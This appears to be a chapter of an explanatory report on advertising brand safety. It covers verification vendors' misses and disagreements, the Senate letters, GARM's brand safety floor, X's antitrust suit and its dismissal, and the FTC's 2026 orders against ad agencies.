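On February 7, 2025, the day the study came out, US Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Amazon, Google, DoubleVerify, IAS and two industry bodies that certify vendors. In their letter to IAS (U.S. Senate, 2025), they asked why its systems had failed, how much it had earned from measuring ads on such sites, and what it would do to show advertisers the pages where their ads ran. They called withholding this information "inexcusable."

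Google said it had acted against the sites the year before, and Amazon said it had now blocked them. DoubleVerify said that one of the sites accounted for only 0.000047% of the ads it had measured in the past 30 days, and that it had blocked tens of thousands of ads there in that time.

That percentage is about one in two million, but it could still represent many ads. One month's share of 10 trillion transactions is about 830 billion, and 0.000047% of that is roughly 390,000 ads. The estimate is rough because the two company figures may not count the same things. The percentage also describes January 2025, whereas Adalytics' pages dated from 2021 to 2023.

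Both vendors changed their products. DoubleVerify blocked the site while it reviewed the case, promised stricter ratings for similar sites, and said it would create a separate category that would let advertisers avoid file-sharing sites. IAS compared its block lists with records from a child protection organization and began adding the missing sites to a list that applies to every customer. It also arranged to use detection lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove online child abuse material.

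IAS already had a tool that could have kept ads off the two sites. In 2023 it introduced an optional category that let advertisers avoid sites with unmoderated user content, and about 1,100 campaigns used it in 2024. After the senators' letter, IAS began urging customers of its reporting platform, by notification, to switch it on. Like YouTube's inventory levels, the setting helps only the advertisers who find it. A block list that applies to every advertiser is a better way to handle material that no legitimate company wants to fund.

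### When vendors rate the same article

If two vendors rate the same page differently, an outsider can see there is a problem without knowing how either vendor works. Smith and colleagues published such a comparison in January 2026. They collected ratings for 3,219 articles on 51 news sites whose pages revealed ratings from DoubleVerify, IAS or Oracle. They found that 44% of the articles had been rated unsafe in some way by at least one vendor.

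Only 672 articles had ratings from more than one vendor. When two vendors rated an article, they disagreed about its overall safety 23% of the time. When all three rated an article, at least one disagreed with the others 42% of the time. The second figure is higher partly because three vendors have more chances to disagree.

Raw agreement can also be misleading. If two vendors each flagged a random 10% of articles, they would agree on 82% of them by luck. The researchers therefore used a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

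**α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)**

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8, and treat 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

| Vendors | Articles compared | Disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAS and Oracle | 329 | 30% | 0.42 |
| Oracle and DoubleVerify | 249 | 14% | 0.53 |
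| IAS and DoubleVerify | 94 | 37% | 0.19 |
| All three | 89 | 42% | 0.35 |

When two vendors disagreed about an article, neither was necessarily wrong, because they were partly checking for different things. IAS checked for 29 kinds of content, DoubleVerify for 17 and Oracle for 10. IAS also doesn't usually give an overall rating, so the researchers counted an article as unsafe if IAS flagged it for anything, though many advertisers would have accepted some of those articles. If every article had one correct rating, at least one vendor would be wrong in each disagreement, and a 30% disagreement rate would mean that IAS and Oracle had an average error rate of at least 15%.

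Comparing the vendors within a single category is fairer. The researchers matched categories with roughly the same meaning and looked at cases where at least one vendor had flagged the article. The vendors disagreed in 231 of 369 cases, or 63%. For hate speech, IAS and Oracle disagreed on 27 of 31 articles. For death, injury and military conflict, they disagreed on 35 of 63. These rates exclude the many articles that neither vendor flagged, and some categories had only a few cases.

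Some of the mistakes are hard to blame on definitions. IAS rated an article about a Samsung phone update as high risk for drugs. Oracle linked a New Yorker article about Black identity to crime. Another article reported nine deaths and 2,750 injuries from exploding pagers in Lebanon, but DoubleVerify didn't flag it for death and injury.

IAS's ratings were also inconsistent with each other. It flagged 179 articles as either "adult" or "sexual content," two categories that ought to overlap heavily, but gave both labels to only 24 of them. It rated twelve articles about sexual assault, sex trafficking or rape as safe in one category and at least medium risk in the other.

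The researchers couldn't say which vendor was most accurate, because nobody had assembled a large set of pages rated by human experts to test the vendors against. IAS has advertised itself as 42% more accurate than its nearest competitor at classifying online content. Without a shared test, advertisers can't easily check that claim.

The study also has a narrower scope than the Adalytics cases. Established news sites publish little content that nearly every advertiser would refuse, so the results are better evidence of wrongful blocking than of missed hate speech. The sample included only publishers that chose to use the vendors' ratings in a way outsiders could see. One of the researchers works for DeepSee.io, Moss's company, which has a commercial interest in the quality of websites.

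### The 70% claim about AI pages

Verification filters pass more than 70% of "AI slop," meaning cheap pages mass-produced with AI to earn ad revenue, according to a July 2026 report by the Association of National Advertisers, the data company Fiducia and the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), which certifies advertising companies. PPC Land's *AI slop wins premium grades* gives the figure as 70% in its headline.

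PPC Land explains that the tests behind the grades covered invalid traffic, which mostly means bots, and whether ads were viewable and measurable. They didn't measure whether a page's content was safe. A page can pass if it loads quickly, attracts real people and puts its ads where visitors can see them. The 70% figure therefore isn't an error rate for the classifiers that DoubleVerify and IAS use to detect hate speech or pornography. Many AI pages, such as lists of recipes, would be safe by those standards anyway.

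The finding still matters to advertisers who use these grades to judge quality. Alliance for Audited Media's *What Advertisers and Publishers Should Know about the New Study* says the makers of such pages often design them to pass verification filters. In some cases, advertisers paid more to appear on these pages than on legitimate publishers' pages, according to Adweek's *AI Slop Is Fooling Advertisers' Verification Tools* (2026). Buyers who bid more for high grades give the makers a reason to pursue the grades and ignore whatever the tests don't measure.

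### Who pays and who checks

Advertisers and publishers both pay the vendors. According to company filings that Adalytics cites, IAS earned $15.7 million from publishers in the first quarter of 2024, and DoubleVerify earned $45.5 million from the selling side of the market in 2023. Fandom listed both companies as partners.

A vendor might therefore hesitate to give a customer's site a bad rating. There is no direct evidence that this happened with Fandom, and news sites that used IAS's code received bad ratings even for harmless articles. Poor classification explains both kinds of error more easily than favoritism.

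The main auditor is the Media Rating Council, which also accredits YouTube. In a letter to the council, the senators pointed out that its 2018 guidelines require vendors to check sites against lists of known illegal sources and to show auditors how they do it (U.S. Senate, 2025). They complained that DoubleVerify and IAS had kept their accreditation despite repeated failures. They asked how many vendors had ever lost accreditation, and whether accredited vendors could keep fees earned from measuring ads on illegal sites.

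As with YouTube, accreditation doesn't establish that a vendor's ratings are right, and even a strict audit might not have caught the Fandom errors. Part of DoubleVerify's accreditation covered brand safety at the "property level," meaning whole sites and apps. Smith and colleagues add that the council's guidelines don't define safe and unsafe content in detail or give examples.

Adalytics has done more than the official auditors to expose these errors, but it isn't neutral, because it sells its own ad measurement services to advertisers. DoubleVerify objects that Adalytics has no accreditation, avoids independent audits and faces a lawsuit over its findings.

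A vendor's mistake mostly harms others. When a vendor misses a harmful page, the advertiser pays for the ad and risks a scandal. If the page contains child abuse material, the advertiser's money may also help keep the site running, which further harms the children in the material. The vendor may lose customers, but only if someone discovers the miss.

Wrongful blocks mostly hurt publishers. At a CPM of $8, publishers would lose about $160,000 on the 19.98 million wrongly blocked impressions in the earlier example if nobody else bought the space, while advertisers would pay only $400 for the 50,000 unsafe impressions that the vendor missed. An advertiser that is unhappy with the ratings can change vendors, but a publisher has to accept whichever vendors its advertisers choose.

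## Shared industry standards and the antitrust cases

DoubleVerify, IAS and Oracle sort articles into different categories, which is one reason their ratings disagree. Before 2018, the largest advertising agencies also had "separate views and vocabulary on harmful content," according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* (2026) against three of them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a US agency that enforces competition law.

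If WPP and Publicis define hate speech differently, a platform can't satisfy both with one rule, but it can disappoint either one without serious consequences. When Havas UK paused its clients' ads on YouTube in 2017, other big agency networks kept buying. A shared set of definitions would make the agencies' demands easier for platforms to meet and harder to refuse. But competitors that make demands together can face challenges under competition law, even if they have good reasons.

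### The agencies' bureau and GARM

In April 2018, the six largest agency groups (WPP, Publicis, Omnicom, Interpublic, Dentsu and Havas) formed the Advertiser Protection Bureau within their American trade association, the 4As. One agency executive said the groups wanted to "become one voice, and stop sending potential mixed signals." That September, the bureau published the first brand safety floor, a list of content that no ad should support, and a framework for grading other sensitive content.

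The bureau had no platform members. A WPP executive compared it to "a police force, but with no laws to apply." In June 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade body for large advertisers, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which also admitted agencies, platforms and advertising technology companies. GARM began working with the bureau a month later and published its own version of the floor in September 2020.

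### The floor and the tiers above it

GARM's *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* originally had eleven categories, including terrorism, hate speech, piracy, illegal drugs and "debated sensitive social issues." Each category has a floor and three levels of risk. These are two examples, slightly shortened:

| Level | Terrorism | Debated social issues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (no ads) | Promotion of graphic terrorist activity | Harmful treatment that demeans a group or incites conflict |
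| High risk | Disturbing depictions of attacks | Discussion in a negative or partisan context |
| Medium risk | Drama, breaking news and opinion pieces | Drama, and news or opinion coverage of partisan advocacy |
| Low risk | Educational material and news features | Educational material and news features |

The floor applies to every advertiser, and the risk levels let each one exclude more. A bank might accept only low-risk content about terrorism, while a streaming service that advertises thrillers might also accept medium-risk content. If a company can accept none, one, two or all three risk levels in each of the eleven categories, it can choose from 4¹¹ (about 4.2 million) combinations, compared with Google's three inventory levels.

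GARM's definitions were meant to end confusion, but they are worded so loosely that two vendors could adopt them in full and still disagree about the same video. The floor for military conflict includes "live action footage" of military actions, but breaking news about military conflict is only medium risk, so a news report with battlefield video seems to fit both. It is also unclear whether the pro-Isis video *Beautiful Nasheed*, with its flag and its song about jihad, is "graphic" enough to fall below the terrorism floor.

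### Adding misinformation

The agencies found misinformation harder to define than terrorism or piracy. The FTC quotes a WPP executive who told GARM in July 2020 that the category was "complicated and important" and that the bureau would rather leave it for later. GARM added the category in June 2022. Its definition covers "verifiably false or willfully misleading content" that is directly connected to harm to users or society.

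According to the FTC, GARM's leader suggested the words "willfully misleading" in November 2021 so that the category would catch Breitbart. The email the FTC quotes is less conclusive. In it, the leader wrote that somebody had given Breitbart's selective use of facts as "an example." This shows that people in the discussion had Breitbart in mind, but they may have been testing the definition on a well-known site rather than writing it to catch that site.

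The FTC also alleges that conservative publishers suffered "dramatic declines" in ad sales around the same time, but its complaint gives no figures. Many advertisers had already left Breitbart during the Sleeping Giants campaign, more than five years before GARM added the category.

### Were members bound?

GARM wrote that its members "will adopt these shared principles in their operations." Platforms would enforce the floor through their own rules, and agencies would use the framework to guide spending for individual campaigns and across the agency. The document contains no penalty for members that ignore it, and the WFA has called the standards voluntary, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*.

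A voluntary standard can still count as an agreement under competition law if competitors promise each other to follow it. The FTC has some evidence of such promises. In July 2019, a Publicis executive drafted a plan for the agencies to alert each other to content they should "avoid and blacklist." WPP wrote in a June 2020 report that everyone must continue to observe the floor. In early 2022, WPP, Publicis and Interpublic told one another how they were directing their clients' ad spending, and Interpublic said it was using NewsGuard's ratings to avoid news sources with a failing grade.

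The best-known piece of evidence is an October 2021 email to the agencies in which GARM's leader twice jokingly quoted the line from the film *Fight Club* about not talking about Fight Club. The FTC treats it as a demand for secrecy. The email suggests that he thought the discussion was sensitive, but the agencies were hardly hiding their cooperation. A vice president of the 4As had publicly said that on safety "media agencies have to put competition aside," a statement that is probably more damaging than the email.

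The FTC chose these excerpts to support its case, and the agencies settled without answering them at a trial.

### X sues and GARM closes

On July 10, 2024, the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing GARM of collusion. X sued the WFA and several large advertisers on August 6, and its chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, said the suit drew partly on the committee's evidence (Fortune, 2024). X alleged that the advertisers had used GARM to organize a boycott after Elon Musk bought Twitter. The suit mostly concerned the first months after the purchase, not the advertiser departures of November 2023.

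The WFA shut GARM down two days after X filed its suit, according to the WFA's *GARM Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* (2022), or three days after, according to the FTC. A non-profit trade body may drop a project that attracts expensive lawsuits even if it expects to win them, so the closure wasn't an admission of wrongdoing.

The House Judiciary Committee's Democrats disputed the accusation in *Delusion of Collusion*. They called the investigation "a failed fishing expedition" and said its real purpose was to silence critics of harmful content.

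That August, the video platform Rumble brought a similar suit against the WFA and others. A judge dismissed it without ruling on the merits, finding that it had no connection with Texas, where Rumble had filed it (JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit*).

### The Omnicom merger order, 2025

In May 2025 the FTC sent subpoenas to 17 companies in the advertising industry, asking whether they had unlawfully agreed to use lists that rate publishers' suitability, Columbia Gorge News reports. It first acted a month later, through its review of Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of Interpublic. The conditions it proposed would bar Omnicom from steering clients' spending according to a publisher's political or ideological viewpoints, unless a client told it to.

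The final order, in September 2025, was broader. MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* notes that "viewpoints" now included views about whether news reporting is accurate. The restrictions also covered lists based on journalistic standards or diversity policies, according to PYMNTS. An agency could no longer avoid the restrictions by saying it had rejected a site for inaccuracy rather than politics.

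Critics argued that the order would hurt Omnicom's clients. The consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge said in *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* that the order was meant to have a "chilling effect" on agencies and that advertisers might lose the most. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, warned in *The FTC's DEI for Conservatives* that the restrictions could stop Omnicom from meeting its obligations.

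### The dismissal of X's suit

US District Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's suit on March 26, 2026, ruling that X had not shown an "antitrust injury." A private company that sues under antitrust law must show that its loss came from whatever made the conduct harmful to competition. A restaurant that loses customers to a better one next door has no antitrust injury, because competition wasn't harmed.

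Boyle found that X complained only that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X," as quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended Tyson Foods. In a typical illegal boycott, a company persuades suppliers or customers to shun its rival. X had not alleged that any competing social media company was trying to "corner the supply market" for online ad space, according to Legal Reader's *Federal Court Dismisses Twitter Lawsuit Against Jaded Advertisers* (2026). Showing that it had lost revenue or had to lower its prices therefore didn't help X, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026) reported.

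Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026) reports that the advertisers had also argued that each made its own business decision. Boyle didn't decide whether they had acted separately, because she held that X would have no antitrust claim even if its allegations were correct.

X appealed, and some specialists thought its legal argument had some merit. In *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, Yun (2026) objected to the idea that a boycott causes antitrust injury only if the victim's competitors are involved. If all the bakers in a town agree not to buy from a flour mill until it changes its terms, the agreement injures the mill directly, even though no rival mill took part.

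The American Antitrust Institute, which supported neither side, argued more narrowly in *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* that Boyle had merged two questions. It said that a court testing for antitrust injury should assume the boycott was illegal and ask whether the plaintiff's losses came from the reduction in competition. X's losses would pass that test. Whether the boycott reduced competition at all is a separate question, and X might still have lost the case on it after establishing injury. The institute took no position on that question.

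### The FTC's case against the agencies

On April 15, 2026, less than three weeks after the dismissal, the FTC and eight states sued Dentsu, Publicis and WPP and settled with all three the same day. The FTC's theory was quite different from X's.

| | X's suit | FTC's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Accused | Advertisers and their trade body | Advertising agencies |
| Alleged agreement | Not to buy ads from X | To use the same brand safety floor |
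| Main economic victim | X, which sells ad space | Advertisers, who buy the agencies' services |
| Alleged loss | Ad revenue | Better, cheaper and more varied brand safety services |
| Result | Dismissed | Settled without a trial |

X accuses advertisers of conspiring, while the FTC treats them as victims of an agreement among ad agencies. The FTC argues that agencies would normally compete on brand safety as they do on price. One might offer strict protection at a high cost, and another wider reach with more risk. Under the FTC's theory, a common minimum standard assured each agency that its rivals would impose the same limits on their clients. The six agency groups handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion spent through US media buyers in 2023, so an advertiser that disliked the standard had few large agencies to turn to.

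Boyle's reasoning doesn't defeat the FTC's theory. The FTC is a public enforcer and doesn't have to show that it was injured. It also accuses competing companies of limiting what they offer their own customers. The Supreme Court has held that competitors can break the law by refusing to compete on services, even if they don't fix prices, and the FTC cites a 1986 case about dentists for this point.

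Still, the FTC doesn't name in its complaint a client that asked for ad space below the floor and was refused, or estimate how much more advertisers paid because of the floor. Its best evidence that agencies would otherwise have competed comes from late 2019, when Publicis decided to write a brand safety guide with "a lot more action" than WPP's and give it only to clients. But the agencies had published their common floor more than a year earlier, so the episode also suggests that they could share a floor and still compete above it.

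The advertisers' role is also awkward for the FTC, because they were supposedly the victims, yet their own trade body founded GARM. The FTC can correctly reply that the agencies wrote the brand safety floor first, but that doesn't explain why so many large advertisers went on to support it.

### What the settlements forbid

No court has decided whether the FTC's account is right. In the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which uses the legal name of WPP's ad-buying arm, WPP "neither admits nor denies" the commission's allegations. The *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Publicis, Inc* (2026) contains the same statement for Publicis and the same prohibitions. To sue, the commission needed only "reason to believe" that the companies were breaking the law or about to. The FTC says one commissioner voted to bring the case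 and the other recused himself. The court then approved the orders, giving them the force of law.

Under the orders, agencies may no longer apply certain criteria, called "covered bases," on their own initiative. These are a publisher's political or ideological viewpoints, including disputes over whether its reporting is true; its adherence to journalistic standards set by others; and its commitment to diversity, equity or inclusion. Fraudulent content is exempt.

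| An agency wants to | Do the orders allow it? |
|---|---|
| Agree with a rival agency to avoid a publisher over its news or political commentary | No |
| Apply its own list of "misinformation" sites to its clients' campaigns | No |
| Use a list a client has expressly asked for, even one based on politics | Yes |
| Offer one client's political list to another client | No |
| Discuss with a client where that client's ads should run | Yes |

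A client may therefore still set its own exclusion list for any reason. It can also have the agency obtain a list from a company such as NewsGuard, as long as the request is the client's own.

The order's ban on an agency's own lists goes further than the FTC's theory of collusion. An agency would break the order if it decided on its own to keep all its clients off sites it considered unreliable. Competition law ordinarily gives a company acting alone much more freedom.

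The orders are narrower than the FTC's announcement suggests. The FTC said they would prevent agreements on "common brand safety standards," but the ban on agreements between agencies covers only news and political or social commentary. Agencies can apparently still share a list of piracy sites or sites with child abuse material. The orders apply only in the United States and exclude purchases "made by demand-side platforms." It isn't clear whether that exclusion also covers purchases that agencies make through those platforms.

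An agency has more work to do if it checks sites separately for each client. JPMorgan Chase's intern could have checked 12,000 sites in about 200 hours. At that pace, an agency would need about 20,000 hours to draw up separate lists for 100 clients, though it could reuse its work on clickbait or pornography, but not its judgments about politics or accuracy. If clients bought the same ready-made list, they would avoid most of this work, but each of them has to ask for it. Many probably won't, just as many advertisers never change Google's default inventory level.

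The orders against WPP and Publicis last ten years. Each company must employ a monitor for up to five years and file annual reports with the FTC that show how many times each publisher appears on clients' political exclusion lists. The orders don't limit what clients put on those lists, but some clients may hesitate to create one if they know the FTC will see the counts.

### Havas and the end of GARM

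The FTC then filed its *Complaint* (2026) against Havas on June 30. Havas accepted a similar order, which a court has since approved. According to the FTC, all of the original six groups are now under such restrictions.

On July 29, the WFA, advertisers' main global trade body, announced that it had settled with X, even though X had lost in court four months earlier. The WFA confirmed that GARM was closed and said it would not restart GARM or form a similar initiative (MLex's *World Federation of Advertisers settles X Corp.'s US group advertiser boycott case* (2026)). In a joint statement, the two sides said they were resetting their relationship, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*.

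GARM had been closed for 20 months when the FTC sued the agencies, so the FTC had to argue that they might resume the alleged conduct. It noted that four days after GARM closed, WPP told business partners it would keep following GARM's standards. It also quoted an October 2024 email in which a trade association executive said the industry would wait to see "where the political chips fall" after the US election.

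### Choosing whom to fund, together or alone

The advertisers' best argument is that nobody has a right to their money. A company can refuse to advertise on X because it dislikes Musk, the posts or the results, and hundreds of companies may reach the same decision after reading the same news. In their reply to X in September 2025, the advertisers said that X had shown "mere possibilities of agreement" (MLex's *Advertisers file replies in support of dismissing X Corp.'s US antitrust claims* (2025)). The companies' varied reasons for leaving are consistent with separate decisions. Verdict's *Why Elon Musk's and X's Lawsuit Against Companies Who Have Stopped Advertising* (2024) adds that the First Amendment was a serious obstacle to X's suit. Penalizing companies for declining to fund speech would itself raise a free speech problem.

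This argument is stronger for individual decisions than for a common floor. An agreement to avoid terrorist propaganda takes little away from anyone, but companies differ much more about partisan commentary. GARM put some of that commentary below the floor, treating brand suitability as a matter of brand safety. An advertiser that wanted to reach a disputed site's audience might then have found its agency unwilling to buy ads there.

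GARM's defenders could argue that misinformation belongs below the floor because advertisers largely agree about it. Ahmad and colleagues found that most company decision-makers strongly preferred to keep their ads off misinformation sites. But an agency needs a list of sites, and people who dislike misinformation can still disagree about which sites publish it.

A shared list also makes mistakes harder to escape. Suppose six agencies are considering a borderline news site, and each has a 50% chance of deciding to exclude it. If they decide separately, the chance that all six exclude it is:

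**0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%**

If the six agencies share one decision, the site has a 50% chance of losing all of them and otherwise keeps them all. If they decide separately, it still loses three on average, but it will almost always keep some. The same applies to mistakes in the other direction. If one agency misses a harmful site, another may catch it, but a harmful site missing from a shared list gets ads from all of them.

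This risk seems worth taking for categories on which advertisers hardly differ, such as child abuse material and terrorism, because a shared list saves work and can harm few legitimate publishers. The case for separate lists is much stronger for misinformation and political commentary. The FTC's orders roughly follow that distinction, although they would follow it more closely if they still let an agency offer its own list for clients to accept or decline.
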